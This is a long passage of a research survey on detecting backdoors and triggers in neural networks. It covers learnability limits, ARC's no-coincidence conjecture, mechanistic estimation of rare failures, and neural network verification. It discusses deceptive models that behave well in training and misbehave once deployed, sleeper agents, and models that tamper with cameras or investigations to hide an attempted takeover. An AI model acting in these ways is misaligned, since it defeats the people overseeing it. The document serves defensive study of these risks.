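Suppose the rule that separates triggers from other inputs reaches the model only through the labels on its training examples. If the attack works, the trained model applies the rule correctly to new inputs, so the training procedure is a learning algorithm for the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule. An attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard to learn.

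Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to give a fixed response to certain lists of 16 numbers. In one version, the trigger was a large number in one secret position. The attacked models applied this rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and both the attacked models and the defender's models stayed at around 50%, which is chance. The attacked models had fitted 82% to 87% of their training examples, but they did so by memorising them rather than learning the rule.

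The weak point is that the defender needs labelled examples of triggers. These were easy to get in this experiment because half of all lists were triggers. But if a backdoor has a single trigger, like the one in `even`, the only example is the trigger the defender is trying to find. Kaneko also tried a defender who had to find examples by searching the attacked model with an existing tool. This worked when the backdoor needed up to eight secret phrases to appear together, though it often took more examples. It mostly failed with ten phrases.

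### How much backdoors resemble deceptive AI

Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors because doing so might help explain deceptive AI models, which behave well until they detect signs that they are no longer in training. In this analogy, f stands for a fully cooperative model, g for a deceptive one, and the distribution for the training data. The trigger stands for an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating. The training process takes the attacker's role, since nobody plants the backdoor.

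The result for unlimited defenders looks encouraging at first, because the voting defender wins exactly when misbehavior is rare compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension. ARC argues that any deception that survives training must be this rare, at least if the amount of training data grows in line with the number of parameters, because further training would correct a deceptive model that often misbehaved on training data.

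But ARC doubts, for convincing reasons, that the voting method would work on a deceptive model. The method relies on the trigger being random, so that fresh samples will miss it and the learner will recover the original function, but a deceptive model's triggers depend on its own reasoning about whether it is being trained. The method also trains new models to check the old one. If ordinary training produced a deceptive model once, it may do so again, and a vote among several deceptive models offers no protection. Choosing a more "normal" function nearby may not help either, since some researchers worry that deceptive strategies are simple and general enough for such methods to favour them.

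Kaneko's theorem covers only rules that a model learns from labelled examples of triggers. A model that infers on its own when to misbehave needs no such examples, so the theorem doesn't help the defender here.

The theorem about circuits is worrying because trained networks are already obfuscated in an informal sense, since researchers still can't read most of what goes on inside them. Training is very unlikely to produce anything as precise as cryptographic obfuscation, but even unintended obfuscation could hide a trigger quite well. On the other hand, the people who train a model can watch the whole process, while the defender in the game gets only the finished function. In the circuit construction, the attacker uses a secret key, and a defender who had it could easily detect the trigger. Records of how a model was trained might help a defender in a similar way. Christiano and colleagues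 would like to see versions of the game that give the defender this kind of information.

Mechanistic defences seem more promising than learning, because they don't repeat the process that caused the problem. A deceptive model presumably contains a mechanism for detecting that it is no longer in training. That mechanism would be active on triggers and inactive on most other inputs, much like the deep leaves of a backdoored tree. The depth rule for decision trees is one of very few mechanistic defences so far, and Read's formula shows how easily a simple version can fail. ARC is nevertheless pursuing this approach. Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) describes ARC's current aim as finding mechanistic explanations of neural networks that can predict when a model will stop behaving well.

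## Short explanations and estimates computed from a model's structure

A defence based on how a model works must reach conclusions about inputs that nobody has tried. A proof would do, but a circuit without triggers may have no short proof that it has none. ARC hopes that such a circuit still has a short explanation, meaning an account of its structure that makes the absence of triggers unsurprising without strictly proving it. ARC has developed this idea into an exact conjecture about circuits, which remains open, and into methods that estimate a neural network's behaviour from its weights. These methods outperform ordinary testing on wide networks with random weights, but they don't yet work on trained networks.

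### An outrageous coincidence

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. For example, nobody has proved that all ten digits are equally common in π. But if 11% turned out to be 3s, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, even if they couldn't turn it into a proof.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states a version of this for reversible circuits, whose gates can all run backwards, so that different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has the property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time checker V, called the verifier, which receives a circuit C and an advice string π, and for which two things are true:

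- For every C that has property P, some π makes V accept, and the length of π is polynomial in the size of C.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, no π makes V accept.

To see why P is so surprising, take n = 20 and treat a random circuit as a random shuffling of all 60-bit strings. About a trillion inputs (2⁴⁰) end in 20 zeros, and each has about a one in a million chance of giving an output that does too. We would expect about a million such cases. The probability that there are none is

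(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ),

which for n = 20 is about 1 in 10^455,000. ARC suggests drawing random circuits with n² layers of n gates each. Writing down such a circuit takes roughly 230,000 bits when n = 20, so there are at most about 10^70,000 of them. Even in this whole collection, we wouldn't expect a single circuit to have P by chance.

Some circuits do have P. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. This circuit has P for an obvious reason, and the conjecture is that every circuit with P has it for some reason that fits in a reasonably short advice string.

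ARC first tried a simpler property, that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. That version was too easy because a verifier could, without any advice, run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1. With P, a typical circuit has enough exceptions that having none would be astonishing, but for large n they are too rare to find by testing.

### Why the verifier may make mistakes

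Property P is closely related to the absence of triggers. Let D be a circuit that outputs 1 on exactly the inputs where some program misbehaves. We can use D to build a reversible circuit that takes three n-bit strings x, y and z. It leaves all three unchanged if D(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z otherwise. When z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has P exactly when the program has no triggers.

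A verifier that never made a mistake would therefore give every trigger-free program a short certificate. That would mean NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists and ARC think is false, so the conjecture uses 99% rather than 100%.

Most of the checkers in earlier sections are sound but not complete. V must be complete but need not be sound. Given the right advice, it has to accept every circuit with P, but it may also accept some without P, since it only needs to detect structure that could produce P. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n. Inputs that end in n zeros give only 2ⁿ different cases, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of an output that also ends in n zeros, so P holds with probability about 1/e, or 37%. There may be no good way to tell which of these circuits have P. V can accept all of them, including the 63% without P, because such circuits are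 a tiny fraction of random circuits.

However, the circuit built from D also has a very unusual structure, since it never changes x or y. The conjecture allows V to accept every circuit of this form, whether or not the program has a trigger. A proof of the conjecture therefore wouldn't supply a backdoor detector, though it would be evidence for the more general idea that very surprising behaviour always leaves a trace in a computation's structure.

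ARC suspects that the conjecture can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics even if it is true, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has P by chance. Somebody might still find a particular V that almost certainly works.

### Evidence for and against the conjecture

Before choosing circuits, ARC tried the same idea on counting triangles, according to a comment under *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The graph has three groups of n points, and any two points from different groups are connected with probability around 1/√n. With n = 10,000 and a probability of exactly 1/100, the average number of triangles is a million, and the standard deviation is only about 2,000. A graph with well over ten million triangles would be an outrageous coincidence.

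The principle is true in this setting. A linear-time verifier, given advice no longer than a fixed multiple of the number of edges, accepts every sufficiently large graph with that many triangles and almost never accepts a random graph. The time limit matters because a slower verifier could just count the triangles. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to other polygons and to permanents, which are computed from tables of numbers and are very hard to calculate exactly. ARC concluded that these settings were too simple to be a real test, and moved on to circuits.

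*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* examines whether the 99% could be higher. A circuit is a false positive if it lacks P but V accepts it with some advice. Deciding whether a circuit lacks P is NP-complete, so a fast method can translate any circuit C into another circuit that lacks P exactly when C is a false positive. A stricter verifier can require advice that makes V accept both C and its translation. Circuits with P still pass, but a false positive passes only if V also wrongly accepts its translation.

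If each round of the second check caught at least half of the remaining false positives, ten rounds would reduce the error rate from 1% to below 0.001%. The proof works with any fixed fraction in place of a half, but it needs the extra assumption that such a fraction exists. The post's author finds this assumption reasonable, while a defender of the conjecture replied that they saw no particular reason to believe it. The running time may also grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

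As of December 2026, nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture. According to its defenders, many theoretical computer scientists think it is false, and so does the researcher who proved the amplification result. But the conjecture is true if NP = coNP, so refuting it would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP. In ARC's experiments on small circuits with property P, the reason each circuit had the property was immediately visible in its structure. That is encouraging, but small circuits have little room for less visible reasons.

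One critic in the discussion argued that most mathematical facts have no explanation shorter than checking them. If a simple program happens to stop after exactly 100 steps, there may be no shorter explanation than running it. An ARC researcher replied that the principle doesn't cover such cases. If 1,024 possibilities each have a 1% chance of some feature, about ten should have it, and none of them needs an explanation. P is different because chance alone shouldn't produce any examples.

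Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks. It requires random networks that behave like random functions, and many don't. Networks built with ReLU, a common component that replaces negative numbers with 0, give increasingly similar outputs on different inputs as they get deeper. Dunbar and Aaronson found that subtracting about 0.4 from ReLU's output prevents this, because its average on bell-curve inputs is then zero. They replace P with the property that no input from a given set makes all of the network's outputs negative.

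According to a note in *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and hasn't worked on it directly for a while, although its research plan partly depends on it. ARC has turned to a more practical goal.

### Matching sampling

The usual way to estimate a network's average behavior is to run it on many random inputs. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), introduced the Matching Sampling Principle, which uses this method as its benchmark. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher, states the principle's average-case form: for any network architecture and any degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, averaged over random networks of that architecture.

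"Mechanistic" here means estimating without ever assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. ARC admits that this isn't a full definition, but illustrates it with an example. Give each whole number up to 2³⁰ a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, then estimate the average score. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find 520 with +1 and 480 with −1. If we use sampling, we assume the rest are similar and estimate 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate can start from the assumption that the scores are balanced and unrelated to each other. The 1,000 checks then give no information about the other numbers, so the estimate is 40/2³⁰, which is practically zero and much closer to the truth.

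The assumptions could have been wrong. ARC claims that in such cases there is a reason they fail, and that someone can give the estimator this reason as advice.

### From the weights to the average output

ARC has made the most progress on multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, which are among the simplest neural networks. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers, then applies a fixed function such as ReLU to each sum. A layer's width is the number of sums it computes.

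Here is a tiny example. Let x1 and x2 be independent random inputs from the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the first layer compute

a = 0.6x1 + 0.8x2 and b = 0.8x1 − 0.6x2.

Both a and b also follow a bell curve with mean 0, and each has variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. By a standard integral, ReLU(a) and ReLU(b) each have an average of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. If the network's output is 3·ReLU(a) − ReLU(b), we can therefore calculate its average, about 0.798, without running the network.

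The next layer is harder because ReLU(a) is 0 half the time, so it doesn't follow a bell curve. Cumulant propagation deals with this by tracking cumulants, numbers that describe the distribution of values at each layer. First-order cumulants are the averages. Second-order cumulants are the variances and the covariances, which measure how pairs of values vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for an exact bell curve, so they measure departures from one.

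In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) carry the cumulants up to a chosen order K through the network, one layer at a time. They calculate exactly how the weighted sums change the cumulants, and for ReLU they keep only the most important terms of a series. This works well in a wide network because each sum adds many small contributions, which brings its distribution back close to a bell curve.

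Two different neurons in a wide random network are only weakly correlated, so dropping the smaller terms of the series adds little error. But a neuron is perfectly correlated with itself, and the terms dropped in that case don't shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate these cases separately and, when K is odd, also track one extra total from the next order. With these corrections, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grows. When they removed the corrections, widening the network did not reduce the error.

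### What works so far

Running an MLP of width n takes about n² steps, and getting the mean squared error down to ε² takes about 1/ε² runs, so sampling takes about n²/ε² steps. Wu and colleagues proved that their best method takes about n/ε² steps, a factor of n fewer. The theorem applies to MLPs with random weights, a fixed number of layers, and polynomial activations instead of ReLU, when the error is small enough compared with the width.

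They tested the method on ReLU networks of width 256, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for the same amount of computation. With four layers, the factor was between 10 and 100. With eight layers, these versions did worse than sampling once K reached 4, although the theory predicts that a wider network would reverse this. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

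These are good results for a very limited problem. A random network does nothing useful, and knowing its average output has no practical use. ARC appears to have no comparable result for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. *A Mike's-Eye View* mentions transformers only as an extension that an academic might take on. ARC has been running a public contest to improve the estimates for random MLPs.

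Trained networks are a bigger obstacle than new architectures. Training can make particular high-order relationships between neurons important, and the method discards these relationships. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. Explaining the models in AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny trained networks (one has 432 parameters), would be a huge milestone.

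### A failure rate of one in a billion

Suppose a model fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of including a failure, so the tester will almost always find none and estimate the failure rate as zero. If a test does hit a failure, the estimate will be at least one in a million, which is a thousand times the true rate. The tester would need about three billion tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

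Now suppose we know that the model causes harm only when three safeguards all fail on the same input. If each safeguard fails on one input in a thousand, a million tests will include about a thousand failures of each, so these rates are easy to measure. If the failures are independent, the rate of harm is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion.

But the million tests can't show that the safeguards fail independently. A hidden component might switch off all three on one input in ten million. That would make failures about a hundred times as common, and a million tests would still miss the problem nine times out of ten. To estimate the failure rate correctly, an estimator has to use the weights to find what causes each breakdown and whether anything connects them.

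Wu and colleagues estimated how often a value inside a random network exceeds a threshold, which is a simpler version of this problem. Their method used about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. With that much computation, sampling is worse than always guessing zero once the true probability is below one in 5,695. Their method's typical error stayed under 30% down to probabilities of about one in 570,000, and it beat all the alternatives they tested down to nearly one in 57 million. One in a billion is beyond that range, though the method might reach it with more computation.

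An estimate that may be off by one in a million can't distinguish a failure rate of one in a billion from zero. An ARC researcher, in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a series of posts by the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, names small estimates being "lost in the noise" as one of the most serious objections.

Even an exact failure rate wouldn't stop an attacker who knows the trigger. For the version of `even` that hides K behind a scrambling function, a good estimator could treat the scrambled values as random and correctly estimate, without finding K, that about one input in 2⁶⁴ fails.

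ARC mainly wants these estimates for training. Ordinary training adjusts a model using examples, so it doesn't teach the model to avoid a catastrophic event that never occurs among them. Training the model to lower the event's estimated probability could make the event less likely before it has ever happened. Wu and colleagues used such estimates to train a small network to imitate a slightly larger random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

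### Recording structure as training creates it

Good obfuscation would defeat any method that starts from the finished weights, for the same reason that no efficient defender can win the backdoor detection game on general circuits. ARC therefore plans to follow the model through training. At the start, the weights are random and the estimator needs no advice. Each training step changes the weights slightly, and ARC plans to update the advice to account for whatever structure the step added. ARC compares this to a proof by induction. Its results on random MLPs are part of the base case, but it doesn't yet have the inductive step.

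In 2026 Christiano replied to Matolcsi's objections by describing the advice more specifically. A network with a trillion parameters would have an explanation with roughly a trillion parameters, which would help answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question that takes n bits to state might need another n bits of advice. Such an explanation is short only compared with a list of everything the model does, and no person could read it.

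ARC hopes the advice will include everything the model has learned. *A Mike's-Eye View* gives the example of a chemical that makes refrigerators work better but damages the ozone layer. If the model learns this during training and people don't, the fact still goes into the advice, and the estimated probability of catastrophe should rise. Extracting the same fact from the finished model might be infeasible.

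This would help the developers who train a model, but not someone who downloads a finished network from a stranger, because they would have no training record, or only one that the stranger supplied. Even for developers, it is still mostly an idea. ARC says that there isn't a single nontrivial problem of this kind that it fully understands, and that continued failure on simple examples would be a huge red flag.

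Under the same account's informal test, an analysis is safe to rely on if it breaks the model into pieces that are each harmless and can't coordinate. Checking one neuron at a time meets the first condition, because a single neuron can't deceive anyone, but not the second, because deception depends on how neurons interact. Gate-by-gate checks fail on Read's formula for the same reason. ARC therefore looks for pieces that are simple and, as far as anyone can tell, unrelated, so that their errors don't add up in a harmful direction.

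### What ARC still lacks

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. The plan in *Returning to ARC* depends on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than producing the behaviour by training, which he thinks is less likely than not.

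Real data is a problem even if both bets pay off. The results on MLPs assume inputs from a bell curve, but nobody can write down the distribution of questions that people ask a chatbot. ARC accepts that it will have to learn about the data from samples. Its justification is that training has shaped the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has shaped the outside world that way. (Attackers who plant harmful training data are an exception.)

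An explanation has to take it as given that "Obama" usually follows "Barack", because that is simply a fact about the data. Matolcsi worried that an explanation could also take it as given that the model always behaves nicely. Christiano replied that ARC now aims to explain everything that happens inside the computation and to take only facts about the data as given, preferably simple ones. "The model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so it shouldn't qualify. This sounds reasonable, but ARC hasn't tested it, and can't until it can explain trained networks on simpler data.

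ARC's plan also needs a mathematical function that scores outcomes, so that there is something to estimate. *A Mike's-Eye View* calls this the most neglected part of the work. A score based on how things look to people would reward a model for hacking the cameras. Christiano suggests using the estimator to find the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. This probability should jump when a model starts trying to take over, even though the calculation doesn't mention "trying". But it might not if the model could make sure that an investigation found nothing.

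Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to close this gap. The idea is to explain why a model normally does well, then flag any input on which it seems to do well for a different reason. For example, the reports from a building's cameras might look fine because the building is safe, or because someone has tampered with the cameras. If this worked, it would catch a deceptive model even when its output looked perfect. But nobody has managed to state the idea as a precise conjecture, and *A Mike's-Eye View* can't explain how it would work and doubts that anyone at ARC can. ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it works on explaining why models do well at all.

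## Neural networks designed or translated for checking

ARC's estimates don't yet work on trained networks, but computer scientists have been proving theorems about such networks for about a decade. Most of these proofs cover either a very small network or, in a larger network, only a tiny region around a single input. To go beyond these limits, researchers have used knowledge of how a network works to shorten proofs, built networks from parts that are easier to analyse, and translated networks into ordinary code. Each approach can reveal some planted triggers, but none has worked on anything close to a current frontier model.

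### Bounding a network layer by layer

A network verifier takes a network, a range of inputs and a statement about the outputs. It tries either to prove the statement for every input in the range or to find an input that violates it. Here is a network with two neurons, where x1 and x2 can each be any number from −1 to 1:

```
a = ReLU(x1 + x2)
b = ReLU(x1 - x2)
score = a + b
```

Suppose we want to prove that the score never exceeds 2.5. The quickest method tracks the range of each value. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so a and b lie between 0 and 2, and the score lies between 0 and 4. This range is too loose, because a score of 4 would require x2 to be 1 in the first line and −1 in the second. The method loses the connection between the two uses of x2, and the Linux verifier loses the same kind of connection when it rejects the program with the 800-byte buffer.

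A better method encloses each ReLU between straight lines. If a sum s lies between −2 and 2, ReLU(s) is never more than s/2 + 1. Adding the two upper limits gives

(x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2,

which is at most 3. This is tighter because x2 cancels out, but it still isn't enough.

The verifier now splits the problem into cases:

- If x1 + x2 is negative, a is 0 and the score is b, which is at most 2.
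- If only x1 − x2 is negative, b is 0 and the score is x1 + x2, which is at most 2.
- If neither is negative, the score is 2x1, which is at most 2.

The score therefore never exceeds 2, which proves the statement.

Larger networks need the same steps at every layer. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the general principle, which is to pass a geometric shape through the network so that it always contains every true value. With suitable shapes, weighted sums lose no precision. Precision is lost only at neurons whose input could be either positive or negative, so those are the neurons to split into a positive and a negative case. Splitting n neurons can require up to 2ⁿ cases.

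### The hardness result

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Turning a 3-SAT formula into a network shows why the problem is hard. The condition "x1 or not x2 or x3" becomes the neuron ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3), which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Each variable x also gets two neurons that compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1). For x between 0 and 1, this difference is 0 only at the endpoints, so requiring it to be 0 forces x to be either 0 (false) or 1 (true). Some input makes all these quantities 0 exactly when the formula has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would solve 3-SAT quickly.

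Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four tools solved all the tests in one set of 100 networks built from such formulas, with up to 100 variables. As with ordinary programs, the worst cases are much harder than most cases people try.

### What the best tools can settle

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with case splitting and runs on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 statements and finding violations of the other 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers made in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second, settling 3,108.

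| Networks | Parameters | Statement to check | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable over set ranges of five inputs | 186 of 186 |
| Controllers with safety certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 | Safety conditions hold in every state within set limits | 12 of 12 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | Small changes to one or more pixels don't change the label | 18 of 18 |
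| Medium image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to the image don't change the label | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small changes to the image don't change the label | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The CIFAR-100 problems were hard partly because their designers had removed the images that a simple method could verify. Transformers are harder to verify because attention involves more complicated operations than ReLU. The two transformers in the competition had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

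A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but that result is somewhat doubtful. The organisers penalised ACT for ten answers on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark's designers had also removed nearly all the images with known violations, so a false proof would hardly ever be caught.

A tool that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, which anyone can run, but it can report that a property is proved without supplying the proof. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal. Until then, users have to trust programs far more complicated than the small checkers of proof-carrying code. Many of these programs also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers, so an answer very close to the limit can be wrong in practice.

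Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One such classifier labelled 83.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, on a test where ordinary networks score above 95%. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% of the images would keep their correct label if each pixel changed by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. A wider version of the classifier was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but the proved share fell to 60.3%, and the share of checks that timed out rose from 6.6% to 14.3%.

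### Triggers inside and outside the checked region

Most of the image results are local, meaning each covers only tiny changes to one image. Suppose an attacker trains a classifier to read any photo with a small black diamond in the corner as a 9. The diamond changes a few pixels by far more than 2/255, so the proof does not cover it, and the classifier could pass every local check and still contain the backdoor.

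If the trigger lies inside the region and violates the statement, a sound verifier can't approve the network. One set of 60 problems in the competition tested something close to this. Its designers had hidden violations where the usual search methods were unlikely to find them. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches by following gradients, found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39. The α,β-CROWN team had designed the problems, and it received a penalty for one answer. So verifiers can find rare triggers that ordinary searches miss, at least in networks with under two million parameters.

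Someone still has to choose a region and a statement that would catch the backdoor. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) does this by limiting the form of the trigger, for example its size. The method combines random sampling with bounds on the network to show that no such trigger has a success rate above a chosen level. It cleared most of the harmless networks in tests on handwritten digits, and produced working triggers for networks that contained backdoors. But a trigger like K, which works on a single input, has no success rate across many images, so this method wouldn't rule it out.

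### Shorter proofs from understanding the model

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved how accurate certain transformers are across all their inputs, not just near one of them. They trained 151 very small transformers, each with a single attention layer, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are few enough to test them all and compare the measured accuracy with the proved accuracy.

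Gross and colleagues measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations needed to carry it out. They tried 102 strategies, including these three:

| Strategy | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Split the model into its separate paths | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention picks out the largest number | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

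The first strategy gives the exact accuracy and needs no understanding of the model. The second uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average of what the four numbers contribute. For the input (12, 50, 7, 30), the proof considers simpler inputs that keep 50 as the largest number and 30 as the last, and fill the other two places with a repeated number, such as (12, 50, 12, 30) and (7, 50, 7, 30). If the model is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original, so the number of cases is on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴.

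The third strategy depends on how the models work. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, almost regardless of the last number in the input. The model then copies whatever receives the most attention. The proof can therefore group together all the numbers that are small enough and assume the worst case for them, instead of checking each one.

Assuming the worst case for each part of a model separately can make a bound too loose to be useful. Suppose one part contributes y and another contributes −y plus a tiny error, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is always close to 0. But if the proof minimises each part separately, it gets 0 for the first (at y = 0) and about −10 for the second (at y = 10), even though y can't have both values at once. Gross and colleagues avoid this by moving the average of the second part, −y, into the first part before minimising.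 Without this step, the third strategy proves an accuracy of only 34.9%.

Some errors have no known pattern to use in a proof. Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each of the matrices behind the attention scores. The errors were small, but the proof had to allow for them combining in the worst possible way, which made the bound useless. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of typical behaviour, which is the approach ARC has taken.

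A proved accuracy of 95.3% leaves nearly 790,000 inputs unaccounted for, more than enough to include a backdoor trigger. However, the second strategy proves the model correct on particular inputs, so any trigger must be among the rest. A cautious user could run the model only on inputs that the proof covers, which would avoid activating the backdoor but wouldn't reveal it.

### Towards larger models

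*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the method to networks that combine rearrangements of four or five objects. A more complete explanation of these networks gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds than earlier explanations did. This is good evidence that proof length can measure understanding, but people still had to write each proof by hand for a particular model and task.

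*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to automate this. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe the activity in all of a model's layers with one list of features. In principle, a proof can follow these features through the model and bound the error at each layer:

error after the layer ≤ K × error before it + new error.

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K is 10 in each layer, an error of 0.01 can grow to 10 after three layers. When the researchers tried the method on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, they got meaningful bounds for single layers but not for the whole model.

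Much of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders in which one feature dominates each neuron. In one layer, the dominant features alone recovered 63% of what the full description did, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The researchers also found significant interactions between features in "sleeper agents", which are language models that other researchers had trained to misbehave on a trigger. Looking for such interactions may help to flag these models, but it doesn't prove that a model has no trigger.

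### Layers that multiply

Another option is to build networks from operations that are easier to analyse. A bilinear layer has no ReLU. Each hidden neuron computes two weighted sums and multiplies them, for example

(x1 + x2)(x1 − x2) = x1² − x2².

The layer's output is therefore a polynomial of degree 2, completely described by a table of how much each pair of inputs contributes. A different layer might compute x1² and x2² separately and subtract them. Its weights would be different, but its table would be the same, provided that both tables split each mixed term such as x1x2 equally between its two entries. Like a reduced decision diagram, the table depends only on the function the layer computes.

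Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, broke such tables into their strongest patterns. In toy tasks, image classifiers and language models, they found that a few interpretable patterns accounted for much of the structure. They could read these patterns from the weights without running the model on any data.

A very rare trigger is also hard to represent with a low-degree polynomial. If the inputs are bits, two different polynomials of degree d differ on at least one input in 2ᵈ. Any change to a single bilinear layer's function therefore changes its raw output on at least a quarter of all inputs. To change the output on only one input in 2⁶⁴, an attacker needs degree 64, and so at least six layers, because each layer doubles the degree. This helps only someone who can compare raw outputs with those of the original network.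 A yes-or-no decision based on the output can still change on just one input.

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, compare whole networks of this kind, including transformers with a suitable form of attention. They calculate a similarity score layer by layer from the weights, without writing out the full network's enormous table. The score is 1 exactly when the two networks compute the same function, apart from a positive scaling factor.

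They tested the score on the black-diamond backdoor. After training a classifier on photos of house numbers, they continued training it with the diamond added to 10% of the images and those images labelled 9. Comparing outputs on clean images or comparing the raw weights didn't reveal the change, but the new score detected it and traced it to the answer 9.

This exposes a planted trigger, but only to someone who has the model from before the attack. Ordinary further training also changes a network, so the score can't show whether a change is malicious. A very rare trigger may barely change the score, because the score averages over random inputs.

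Evidence is mixed on whether bilinear models perform as well as standard ones. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe bilinear transformers as comparable to standard ones on language tasks, but their largest test used a two-layer language model. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) reports that bilinear layers sometimes perform worse than the best standard layers and need more data. It proposes a modified layer that closes the gap while keeping much of the useful structure. Language models in use still mostly have layers that can't be written in this form, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes, so developers would also have to train new models from scratch.

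### Networks made mostly of zeros

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) kept standard transformer parts but forced most of the weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections for a person to trace. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string.

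For each task, the researchers removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance. The parts that remained were about 16 times smaller than those left in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. The quotation-mark task needs only nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has appeared, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

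Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues inferred from this mechanism that a long list would dilute the average, and the full model did fail on longer lists. The same inputs also caused ordinary models of similar ability to fail.

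That was an accidental flaw in the part of the model being studied. A planted trigger might be somewhere else. Pruning keeps only what a task needs, so if the task's examples never include the trigger, pruning is likely to leave out the part that recognises it. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. To rule out a backdoor, someone would have to explain the other 32 and everything they lead to. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models, but an attacker can use the weights that remain unexplained.

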